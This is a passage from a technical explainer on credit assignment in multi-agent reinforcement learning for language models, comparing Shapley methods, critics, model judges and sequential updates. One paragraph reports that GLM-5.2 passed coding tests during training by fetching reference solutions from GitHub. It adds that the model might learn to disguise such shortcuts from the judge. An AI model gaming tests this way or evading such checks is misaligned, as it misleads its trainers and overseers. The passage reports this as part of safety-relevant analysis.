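SHARP also beat three other multi-agent systems, G-Designer, CARD and COA. *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports an average gain of 14% over multi-agent baselines, but this is a relative gain, and the baselines include the untrained team. The gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, or about 6%. It is largest on MuSiQue, where it amounts to seven or eight of the 200 test questions. With that many questions, a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

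In the ablations, accuracy on MuSiQue was 47.0% with neither kind of credit, 47.6% with planner credit only, 48.0% with worker credit only and 50.8% with both. The researchers conclude that the two kinds reinforce each other, which is possible, but the separate gains equal one and two questions, too few to establish an interaction.

Computing credit for every worker nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. A fairer test would give the shared-reward method the same training time, for example by letting it sample larger groups.

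Most worker calls made no difference to the answer. With SHARP, 13.0% were useful, up from 11.0%, and 4.4% were harmful, down from 5.5%. The remaining 83% had a marginal credit of 0. Some of these calls were probably redundant, but leave-one-out can't distinguish a useless call from one that another worker duplicated.

### Dividing praise and blame among messages

Yang and colleagues propose using actual Shapley values and then dividing each agent's share among its messages. They present the method as theory and report no experiments.

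When the team succeeds, a judge labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall effect on the team, −1 if it works against that effect, and 0 if it does neither. If agent $i$ wrote $k_i$ messages with labels $s_{i,t}$ and an average label of $\bar s_i$, message $t$ gets

$$r_{i,t}=\phi_i\Big(\frac{1}{k_i}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)\Big)$$

Suppose an agent has a Shapley value of 0.4 and wrote two messages, labelled +1 and 0. With $\lambda=0.25$, the messages get rewards of 0.25 and 0.15. These rewards always add up to the agent's Shapley value, so a mistaken label can shift credit between the agent's own messages but not to a teammate.

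When the team fails, Yang and colleagues instead look for the first message that set it on course to fail, using a judge to check partial transcripts in a binary search. They then train the model to prefer a better message at that point. Later attempts at repair aren't penalised for the original error. But the binary search is reliable only if a transcript keeps failing the judge's check after the first error, so it can miss that error if a later message successfully repairs it.

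They don't use Shapley values when the team fails, because the shares would add up to 0 and so offer little guidance. But the shares can still be informative. If A alone would have earned 1, B alone would have earned 0, and the two together earned 0, A's Shapley value is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. If every coalition fails, however, all the shares are 0.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the Shapley value discourages copying, because a duplicate adds almost nothing. Their argument holds for leave-one-out, but in the example with two date readers, the Shapley value still gives the redundant reader 1/6.

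### Payments between self-interested agents

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to a different problem, in which each agent has its own reward and can transfer some of it to the others. The method uses prompts to guide the agents' reasoning and negotiation, and does not train any weights.

In the Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 unit of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Without a transfer of reward between them, neither has a reason to pull the lever. Both are equally necessary, so the Shapley value gives each half of the net gain of 9. The agent at the door therefore transfers 5.5 to the other, and both end up with 4.5. Agents that all receive the same team reward don't have this conflict, so they don't need a transfer to resolve it.

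The formula for longer tasks in *Shapley-Coop* uses the full team's leave-one-out difference in every term of the Shapley sum. The weights add up to 1, so the result is the leave-one-out contribution. In the Escape Room, if an agent alone earns nothing, this formula would assign each agent all 9 points.

Hua and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated software company, where they compared each role's share of the reward with an estimate of its share of the work, based on its code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. They report strong agreement, and most reward shares were close to the estimated range. On one of the two projects, though, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, when the officer had done an estimated 5% to 12% of the work and the programmer 31% to 47%.

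## Learned critics, model judges and token-level feedback

Replayed continuations, leave-one-out contributions and Shapley values all require running at least part of the team again. A critic avoids these extra runs by predicting the reward still to come. GRPO has no critic, but several recent systems add one back. Other methods use a language model that reads the record of a rollout and either rates each agent or helps produce a separate signal for each token.

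### A prediction at every turn

A group mean estimates the expected reward once, at the start of the task. A critic estimates it again after every turn. Write $h_t$ for the record at the start of turn $t$, $r_t$ for the reward that turn earns, and $V(h_t)$ for the critic's prediction of the total reward from then on. The credit for turn $t$ is the *temporal-difference error*

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$$

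The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The examples here use $\gamma = 1$, and the prediction after the last turn is 0.

Suppose the date-sorting team has two turns, and the tests run only at the end. The critic predicts a reward of 0.4 at the start and 0.8 after a promising first turn. In the second turn the models break the program, so the reward is 0. The first turn gets a credit of +0.4 and the second gets −0.8. If the baseline were a group mean of 0.4 instead, both turns would get −0.4. The critic's two credits add up to −0.4, but only the turn that broke the program gets a negative credit.

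This works only if the critic's predictions are accurate. An error in $V(h_t)$ only adds noise, as in any baseline, but an error in $V(h_{t+1})$ can bias the credit because that prediction depends on what the agents wrote in turn $t$. If the critic consistently undervalues programs that pass dates as objects, training will push the models away from date objects, no matter how many rollouts are used.

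Using a later prediction in place of the actual outcome is called *bootstrapping*. PPO controls how much it relies on bootstrapping with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

With $\lambda=0$, the first turn in the example keeps its +0.4. With $\lambda=0.5$, it gets $0.4-0.5\times0.8=0$. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and it gets −0.4, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

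### One critic for the team or one for each agent

A *central critic* predicts the team's reward from the histories of all the agents, while a *per-agent critic* uses only one agent's history. Both are needed only during training, so the agents can still work separately afterwards.

With a central critic, agent $i$'s update at turn $t$ is proportional to

$$\delta_t\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

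The credit $\delta_t$ has no agent index $i$, so if model A writes a correct half and model B writes a wrong one in the same turn, both receive the same credit. COMA's critic avoids this by comparing alternative actions for each agent, but a critic that estimates only the value of the state cannot make that comparison.

Per-agent critics behave differently. Suppose A's half is right 75% of the time and B's 50%. They write their halves in the first turn and only tidy the comments in the second, and neither learns anything about the other's half in between. If all the critics are accurate, the credits for the first turn are:

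| A's half | B's half | Central critic, both models | A's own critic | B's own critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | +0.625 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| right | wrong | −0.375 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| wrong | right | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

A's critic has no information about B's half, so it averages over B's possible results, and A gets +0.125 for a correct half whatever B did. But this only postpones the noise from B. A's critic predicts 0.5 after a correct half, and the final reward is either 1 or 0, so A's tidied comments get +0.5 or −0.5 depending on B. The central critic correctly gives the comments 0.

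The central critic merges agents' credit only when they act at the same moment. If B reads A's half before writing its own, the training program can run the critic between the two messages. The change in the critic's prediction after each message then estimates the sequential aristocrat utility of the agent that wrote it.

Per-agent critics are also harder to train. If B's success rate improves from 50% to 90%, the correct prediction after A gets its half right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although nothing in A's history has changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, note that central and per-agent critics both give the right gradient on average once the critics have converged, but that per-agent critics are less likely to converge while the other agents keep changing. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized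 LLM Collaboration* points out that a central critic has the difficulty of working out the state of the task and what each agent knows from long text histories.

### CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC

Liu and colleagues, whose group also developed MAGRPO, compared it with CoLLM-CC, which uses a central critic, and CoLLM-DC, which uses a separate critic for each agent. Each team had two agents working in parallel. The writing tasks were the summaries and introductions from the MAGRPO experiments. In the coding task, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function for a 4-billion-parameter model, and the pair had up to two turns to solve each problem from CoopHumanEval.

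The remaining two tasks took place in Minecraft and lasted four turns each. In one, the agents, each with its own materials, built letters out of blocks. In the other, they built a house while fending off spiders. The building score is the overlap between the finished structure and the target, divided by the total space the two occupy. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over five runs. Each single model is about as large as the two agents combined.

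| Task | Single model, GRPO | Single model, critic | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 91.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Code, pass rate | 61.8 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft letters | 46.1 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft house | 54.6 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

In coding, the central critic sped up learning but hardly improved the final result. CoLLM-CC became stable after about 2,000 steps and MAGRPO after about 5,000, and their final pass rates differed by less than a point. Per-agent critics did badly, and their results fluctuated late in training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward, since a single wrong token can make a program fail.

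The largest gap is in the letter-building task, where CoLLM-CC scored 68.5% and MAGRPO 50.6%. A critic should help most in this kind of task, because it is hard to tell from a reward given after four turns how much each turn contributed. But the critic was not the only difference between the methods. MAGRPO drew only two samples at each point, instead of the four it used for writing and code, which made its baseline much noisier. Both kinds of critic also received the turn number and how much of the task was complete. In the house-building task, CoLLM-CC led MAGRPO by only 1.8 points and scored below both trained single models, although these had just one turn.

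CoLLM-CC gives both agents the same credit at each turn, so its gains can't come from identifying which agent helped. They show that reducing noise over time is useful by itself, at least in teams of two.

### The cost of branching rollouts

MAGRPO used only two samples in Minecraft because this version of it branches. At every turn, the team writes $K$ joint outputs in response to the same history. Each of them leads to a new history, where the team writes $K$ more. With $n$ agents and $H$ turns, one task takes

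$$n\,(K+K^2+\dots+K^H)=\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

model calls. For two agents, four samples and four turns, this is $2\times(4+16+64+256)=680$. With two samples it is 60. A method with a critic can learn from a single conversation, which takes eight calls, though it also has to run and train the critic.

Branching compares outputs written from identical histories. Liu and colleagues calculate that it divides the variance of the first turn's gradient by $K^H$, or 256 with four samples at each of four turns, if all the endings give independent estimates. They cannot be fully independent, because all 256 endings follow from only four first-turn outputs. The extra endings don't reduce the noise from sampling so few first-turn outputs, so branching lowers the variance by less than the formula suggests.

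A group-based method also doesn't have to branch. The original version of MAGRPO used separate conversations, and running four of them for four turns takes only 32 calls. The Minecraft results therefore show that a critic beats a small branching tree, but not how it would compare with a larger number of separate conversations.

### When a critic helps a single model

There is far more evidence on critics for models that work alone. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. The study varied the batch size (the number of rollouts in each update), how heavily PPO bootstrapped, and the task.

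Their explanation uses the distinction between noisy and biased credit. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient. It is 1 when they point the same way, and bias can lower it. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the update from a single rollout, relative to the squared length of the average update. With $B$ rollouts per batch, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is roughly

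$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch removes noise but can't raise the result above $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$.

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

PPO's updates are better than GRPO's below 1,500 rollouts and worse above that. When Wei and colleagues measured the gradients in a simulated running task, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosines. The noise also grew with the length of the task, and GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with five actions per episode to 4,032 with 200.

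The language-model runs followed the same pattern. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, which gave GRPO groups of only two and four answers. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

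The advantage in GPU time also shifted from PPO to GRPO as batches grew. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time (91 hours against 342). At a batch of 2,048, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18% to 29% less GPU time.

The comparison with GRPO also depends on how heavily PPO bootstraps. GRPO overtook the version that bootstrapped most in six of seven settings, but often only tied with the versions that bootstrapped less. In the control tasks, a version with $\lambda=1$ did almost exactly as well as the one with light bootstrapping, so most of the benefit there came from having a good baseline at each step.

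The critics had two advantages in this study. Wei and colleagues trained them before reinforcement learning began and gave them information hidden from the model: reference solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. A critic for an open-ended task would not have such information. The terminal results also come from one training run per configuration.

None of these runs involved a team. The shared reward makes each agent's update noisier, so by the same reasoning critics should stay useful at larger batch sizes in a team than with one agent. But in a parallel team, a central critic that estimates value from the situation alone removes the noise from earlier turns and leaves the noise from what teammates write in the current turn.

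### Why Z.ai returned to a critic

The Chinese company Z.ai switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic for its open model GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO). SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had also built the training system for GLM-5.3 on SAO.

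Hou and colleagues object to groups mainly because they cause delays. Rollouts in coding tasks vary widely in length, so an efficient system updates the model as soon as each one finishes. GRPO can't use any rollout in a group until the slowest is done, and by then the model that produced the early ones is out of date. Some settings also allow only one attempt at each prompt, for instance when the environment changes in response to the model's actions. SAO therefore takes one rollout per prompt and uses a critic as the baseline.

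The critic itself needed several measures to work well:

- It gets a large amount of training before reinforcement learning starts, because an untrained critic gives poor credit exactly when the model begins to learn.
- It gets two updates for each update of the model, so that its predictions keep up.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they made its training unstable.
- The credit calculation skips text that came from tools, linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

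*Li²SAO* (2026) takes the errors of an untrained critic as its central problem.

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved 23.0% of the real software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. On four mathematics benchmarks, SAO scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than GRPO. Both methods excluded tokens whose probability had changed too much since generation. Without that rule, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps.

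Most of SAO's lead in mathematics seems to come from how it trains the critic. A version with the token rule but without the other measures led GRPO by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. Both methods used batches of 128 rollouts, a size at which Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead on long tasks. Teams have the same waiting problem, often in a worse form, because a rollout ends only when its slowest agent has finished.

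### Credit from a model that reads the record

A value critic predicts one number for a situation. A language model acting as a judge can instead read what each agent wrote and rate the agents separately. In the date-sorting program, it might detect without further runs that A's function reads every date correctly while B's function sorts them backwards.

LLM-MCA uses a language model as a central critic. According to Zhang, the model reads the whole interaction, identifies what each agent contributed and writes an assessment of each one's credit. In QLLM, also in Zhang's survey, a language model writes a Python function that computes the credit, and people can inspect the function before training starts. In *LangMARL* (2026), both the credit and the agents' policies are text, so training revises the text of the policies.

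A model judge has an advantage over a numerical critic because it understands what each agent wrote, but it can still assign credit incorrectly. If the judge prefers code with confident comments, that bias recurs in every rollout, so a larger batch won't remove it. Training then increases the bias's effect, because agents are rewarded for writing such comments and write more of them. M-GRPO is exposed to this risk because a judge supplies half of the sub-agent's reward.

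SEPO, from Li and colleagues, limits how much such ratings can matter. It uses the same thinker and solver as CCPO. A program first scores the solver's answer as +1 or −1. Each agent then rates itself and its partner, and the thinker's score is

$$s_{\text{thinker}}=\eta\,p_{\text{self}}+(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{peer}}$$

where $p_{\text{self}}$ is the thinker's rating of itself, $p_{\text{peer}}$ is the solver's rating of the thinker, and $\eta$ sets how much the self-rating counts. The solver's score works the same way. SEPO turns each score into a bonus $b$, which changes the agent's reward by a fifth of its value:

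$$R_{\text{thinker}}=\begin{cases}+1+0.2\,b & \text{if the answer is right}\\-1-0.2\,b & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If $b$ lies between −1 and 1, a right answer gets a reward of at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8, so the ratings can never give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. Li and colleagues describe SEPO as an empirical addition to the program's verdict, with no theoretical guarantee that it assigns credit correctly.

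GRPO's normalisation can undo much of this protection. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and the thinker's bonus is 1 in one rollout and 0 in the others. The rewards are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. These are the same advantages as when only one of four answers is right. In such groups the ratings alone determine the advantages, however small their weight. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would keep their influence small.

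The self-ratings can also stop measuring contribution. Suppose training updates the tokens in which an agent rates itself, and the bonus rises with the rating. An agent that expects the answer to be right with probability $p$ then gains from a higher rating when $p>0.5$ and from a lower one otherwise, so it would learn to report whether the team will probably succeed rather than how much it contributed.

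Agents' ratings of each other are probably more reliable than their ratings of themselves. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 agents judge one another's answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, peer ratings tracked accuracy more closely than self-ratings. The ratings also depended on whether the judge knew who had written an answer, where the answer appeared and how strict the judge was. These agents had nothing to gain from a high rating, unlike agents in training.

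A safer use of a judge is to choose which part of a rollout to evaluate. In PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge picks the part that seems decisive. The program then runs new continuations from that point and assigns credit based on their results. A poor choice wastes computation on an unimportant step, but output that appeals to the judge earns no credit unless the continuations also do well.

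Z.ai also gave a judge a limited role, using it to block shortcuts during GLM-5.2's training. The model sometimes passed coding tests by fetching the reference solution from GitHub, and it did so more often than its predecessor. Fixed rules flagged suspicious tool calls, and a separate language model judged whether each one was a shortcut. If it was, the system returned dummy data and let training continue. The judge's verdict could not add to the reward, although a model might still learn to disguise its shortcuts.

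### Turning messages into token-level credit

A judge gives a whole message one rating, whereas *on-policy distillation* gives every token its own signal. The model being trained writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. *MAS-OPD* applies this to teams with a separate teacher. It also computes the teacher's signal under another role's instructions, and the difference between the two signals shows which tokens suit the agent's own role.

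Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. Their method, OPSD4MAS, gives the teacher copy information from later in the conversation. If a verifier points out an arithmetic mistake, the solver's own model can then show which of its earlier tokens it would have avoided had it known. For each message, training works as follows:

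1. An external language model reads up to four of the messages that came next and extracts short facts from them, such as corrections, warnings and confirmed claims.
2. It checks whether each rollout for the same problem followed or violated each fact. The program ranks facts higher if rollouts that followed them did well or rollouts that violated them did badly.
3. The program removes one fact at a time and measures how this changes the probabilities of the message's tokens. It keeps a fact only if the fact has enough influence, mostly in the direction of the message's GRPO advantage.
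4. The model scores the message again with the remaining facts $F$ in its prompt.

The credit for token $t$ of message $y$ is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h,y_{<t},F)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h,y_{<t})$$

where $h$ is the conversation before the message. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the team had to factor 2,123, and a later message corrected an earlier claim that it equals 13 × 163. The correct factors are 11 and 193. If such a correction lowers the probability of a wrong digit from 0.6 to 0.1, that digit gets a credit of $\ln(0.1/0.6)=-1.79$, while tokens it doesn't affect get about 0.

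Training adds this signal to the ordinary GRPO update, using Dr. MAS's separate statistics for each agent, and gradually reduces the signal's weight. After training, the agents no longer need the facts or the external model.

Wang and colleagues trained solver–verifier teams of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The table compares OPSD4MAS with Dr. MAS's version of GRPO. The single-attempt columns give average accuracy in percent, and the other two give the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

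| Benchmark | Questions | GRPO, one attempt | OPSD4MAS, one attempt | GRPO, four attempts | OPSD4MAS, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 83 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 91.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 48.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 47.8 |

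The headline gain of up to 20 points is for four attempts on the two AIME exams, or six of the 30 questions on each. With one attempt, the average gain over the six benchmarks is 8.9 points, but this average gives each AIME exam as much weight as MATH500. Weighting every question equally would reduce the gain to about 3.7 points. One-attempt scores improved on all six benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the published scores don't show how much results vary between training runs.

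Without its full filtering, the method did worse than GRPO alone. Averaged over AMC23 and the two AIME papers, GRPO scored 49.6% with one attempt. Giving the teacher the raw later messages lowered this to 33.2%. Extracted facts scored 42.6% unfiltered and 43.0% when ranked by how well rollouts did. The full method, which checks each fact's direction, scored 64.9%. Unfiltered conversation contains mistakes and remarks about unfinished work, and a model that learns to agree with those gets worse. Part of the gain may also come from the external model, whose help the GRPO team did not have.

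That check also limits what OPSD4MAS can teach a team about who helped. In the date-sorting program, suppose A's function is right, B's is wrong, and a reviewer later confirms that A's function works. This fact would make A's tokens more likely, but the program failed, so A's advantage is negative and the filter rejects the fact because the two directions disagree. A fact that exposes A's mistake in a successful rollout fails the check for the same reason. When all rollouts in a group get equal rewards, their advantages are zero, so a fact has no direction to match. OPSD4MAS can show which tokens in a message deserve more of the credit or blame, but the team's reward still determines whether the message gets credit or blame.

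## Training one agent at a time

Counterfactuals, critics and model judges are used to estimate the separate contributions of agents that learn together. A simpler option is to train one agent and *freeze* its teammates, keeping their weights fixed. If only model A learns, model B becomes part of A's environment, and its output can vary even when its input is the same. The training program updates A only on A's own tokens and treats B's as given text. The team reward then serves as A's reward, because it doesn't have to be divided among several learners.

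Freezing B does not make that reward less noisy. Suppose B's half of the date-sorting program is right 20% of the time. A correct half from A still earns 0 in four out of five rollouts. A's update in any one batch is the same as with MAGRPO, but B now stays the same from one batch to the next.

A frozen teammate also makes the noise easier to reduce. When the two models write in parallel, the program can generate many halves from B once and reuse them throughout training. The reward for a correct half from A has a standard deviation of 0.4 when the program tests it with one half from B. Averaging over 16 halves from B lowers this to 0.1 but requires 16 test runs.

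The temporal question remains too, since GRPO still gives all of A's own steps the same advantage.

### Kimi K2.5

The best-documented large system of this kind is Moonshot's Agent Swarm, in which only the orchestrator learns. Moonshot calls the training method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The sub-agents are frozen and run on saved intermediate versions of the model. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives ambiguous credit and unstable training as reasons for freezing them. The orchestrator treats a sub-agent's reply as an observation, much like a search result. To save computation, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

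The update is close to GRPO. It samples several responses to each problem and subtracts their mean reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to counter what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, a local optimum in which the orchestrator does all the work alone. This term also rewards creating useless sub-agents, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could still raise that share by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the final result.

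Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps* in each attempt, which approximates how long a user would wait. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If one orchestrator step starts three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 steps evenly among the three would reduce the count to 19, but adding sub-agents without shortening the longest job would not reduce it.

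The table compares the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on two public search benchmarks and one of Moonshot's own. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Part of the BrowseComp gain comes from managing long histories, since each sub-agent keeps its own working memory and returns only what is relevant. A single agent that discarded old history when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot designed its own benchmark around tasks that benefit from parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

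These comparisons show that the swarm performs better than one agent, but not that freezing the sub-agents works better than training them. In the M-GRPO experiments, however, training both the lead agent and its sub-agent gave better results than training the lead agent alone. That system had one sub-agent model and a judge to score its work, so assigning credit was easier than with a hundred sub-agents.

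There is no clear sign that Moonshot has since changed the design. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.6 expanded the swarm to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, but treats those numbers as evidence of deployment, not of a training method. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, an undated help page, compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the sub-agents to players, and confirms that only the orchestrator learns. For the later K3 model, Kimi describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 sub-agents working at once, but this example doesn't show how Moonshot trained the swarm.

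### Taking turns

A frozen teammate limits what the team can achieve. If B always passes dates as text, the best A can learn is to do the same. A program can remove this limit by training A with B frozen, then B with the new A frozen, and so on. Each turn needs fresh rollouts, so each batch improves only one agent.

With accurate gradients and small enough steps, no turn lowers the team's reward, but the team can still settle on the lower-scoring interface in the earlier example. There, the program scores 1 if both halves use interface X, 0.6 if both use Y, and 0 if they differ. Suppose A starts out picking X 90% of the time and B 10%. The table gives the team's average reward when each agent trains until it stops improving.

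| Order of training | At the start | After the first agent's turn | After the second agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| B, then A | 0.14 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When A is trained first, it earns 0.10 for X and 0.54 for Y, because B usually picks Y. A therefore switches to Y, even though X is the better interface. B then gains nothing by switching to X, so both agents keep picking Y in later turns. When B is trained first, it switches to X instead, because A usually picks X.

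Small simultaneous updates would lead this team to X, because B would gain more from changing than A would and so changes faster. Training A to completion while B is frozen therefore causes a failure that joint training avoids. Shorter turns would help. But when both models start at 30%, alternating leads to Y whichever model trains first, and so does joint training.

A temporary bonus can also change the outcome. If A earns an extra 0.5 for using X, it keeps X despite B's habit. B then learns to match it, and the program can withdraw the bonus without either agent switching back. PARL's reward for creating sub-agents works similarly. In both cases the designer must know in advance which behaviour to encourage.

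### HAPPO and sequential updates

Collecting new rollouts for every turn takes a lot of compute when the agents are language models. Updating all the agents from one batch takes less, but large updates can conflict. Training both models to completion on rollouts from the original team would make A switch to Y to match B while B switched to X to match A, and every program would crash.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba et al., 2021) addresses this problem with heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO), which updates the agents one after another from the same batch. Each update accounts for the ones before it. The agents can have separate weights, and the reward need not be a sum of individual contributions.

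The method relies on the same step-by-step decomposition that Kuba and colleagues used to analyse noise. For two agents, it is

$$A(y_A,y_B)=A_A(y_A)+A_B(y_B\mid y_A)$$

The left side is the advantage of the pair's joint output. The right side adds A's advantage, averaged over what B might do, to B's advantage given what A did. For example, when both halves from the evenly matched pair are correct, the joint advantage of 0.75 is the sum of 0.25 from A and 0.5 from B. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023) concludes from this that an agent that improves its own term also improves the joint advantage.

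In each round, HAPPO puts the agents in a random order. The first agent makes a PPO update with a limited step size. Each later agent does the same, but calculates its expected advantage using the new policies of the agents before it. Kuba and colleagues prove that, in theory, the joint policy never gets worse from one round to the next. As with the earlier convergence results, a team that always uses Y satisfies this guarantee even if it never changes.

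One drawback of HAPPO is that it cannot update the agents in parallel, because each agent's update has to wait for the ones before it (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem*, 2022).

### Correcting for teammates that have changed

The batch was collected before A changed, so B's update needs a correction. HAPPO weights each rollout by how much more or less likely A's output has become. Suppose an update lowers A's chance of picking X from 90% to 80%. Rollouts in which A picked X then get a weight of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and those in which it picked Y get 0.2/0.1 = 2. Y earned B an average of 0.06 in the old batch, and weighting raises this to 0.12, which is what B would earn with the new A.

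For agent $k$, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the agents already updated:

$$w_k=\prod_{i<k}\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

HA-GRPO is a version of HAPPO without a critic. It takes the advantage from a group of team rewards, as MAGRPO does, and multiplies it by $w_k$. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, this weighting makes the update right on average for the changed team, but the update's variance can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated.

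The growth comes from multiplying the ratios. A's ratio averages 1, and its square averages $0.9\times0.89^2+0.1\times2^2=1.11$. If every agent changes by this much and the agents choose independently, the average squares multiply. For the tenth agent, $w_k^2$ averages $1.11^9$, or about 2.6, so 1,000 rollouts are roughly as informative as 390 unweighted ones, and for the fiftieth agent they are only as informative as about six.

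Long outputs can cause the same problem in a small team, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the square of each token's ratio averages 1.01 regardless of the preceding text, the squared ratio for a 500-token message averages about 145, so one earlier agent is enough to make most of the batch useless.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reduces the noise by separately clipping the ratio of the agent that is learning and the cumulative ratio of the agents before it. This introduces bias, because some rollouts no longer have the weight that would match the changed team. In the small games that Deshmukh and colleagues used to test COSAC, HA-GRPO did worse than MAGRPO, which makes no correction.

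A sequential team often doesn't need the weights. If B reads A's half before writing, its best response to interface X is to use X, however often A picks it. Changing A alters how often B sees each case, but not what B should do in it. COSAC therefore updates the agents in the order in which they act and judges each output given the text before it. The agents that act later have not changed yet, so their old policies still give the right continuations. The drawback is that B trains on a slightly outdated mixture of cases. Updating B first would remove the advantage of this order, because A's credit depends on how B responds.

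The correction matters more in a parallel team. B never finds out which interface A chose, so B's best choice depends directly on how often A picks each one.

### One model in every role

When all the roles share one set of weights, there is no need to choose which learns first, because each update changes every role. The program also has only one model to store and train. However, no role can be truly frozen while another trains, because training the coder also changes the tester. The program can instead train against a saved copy of the model, as Moonshot does with its sub-agents.

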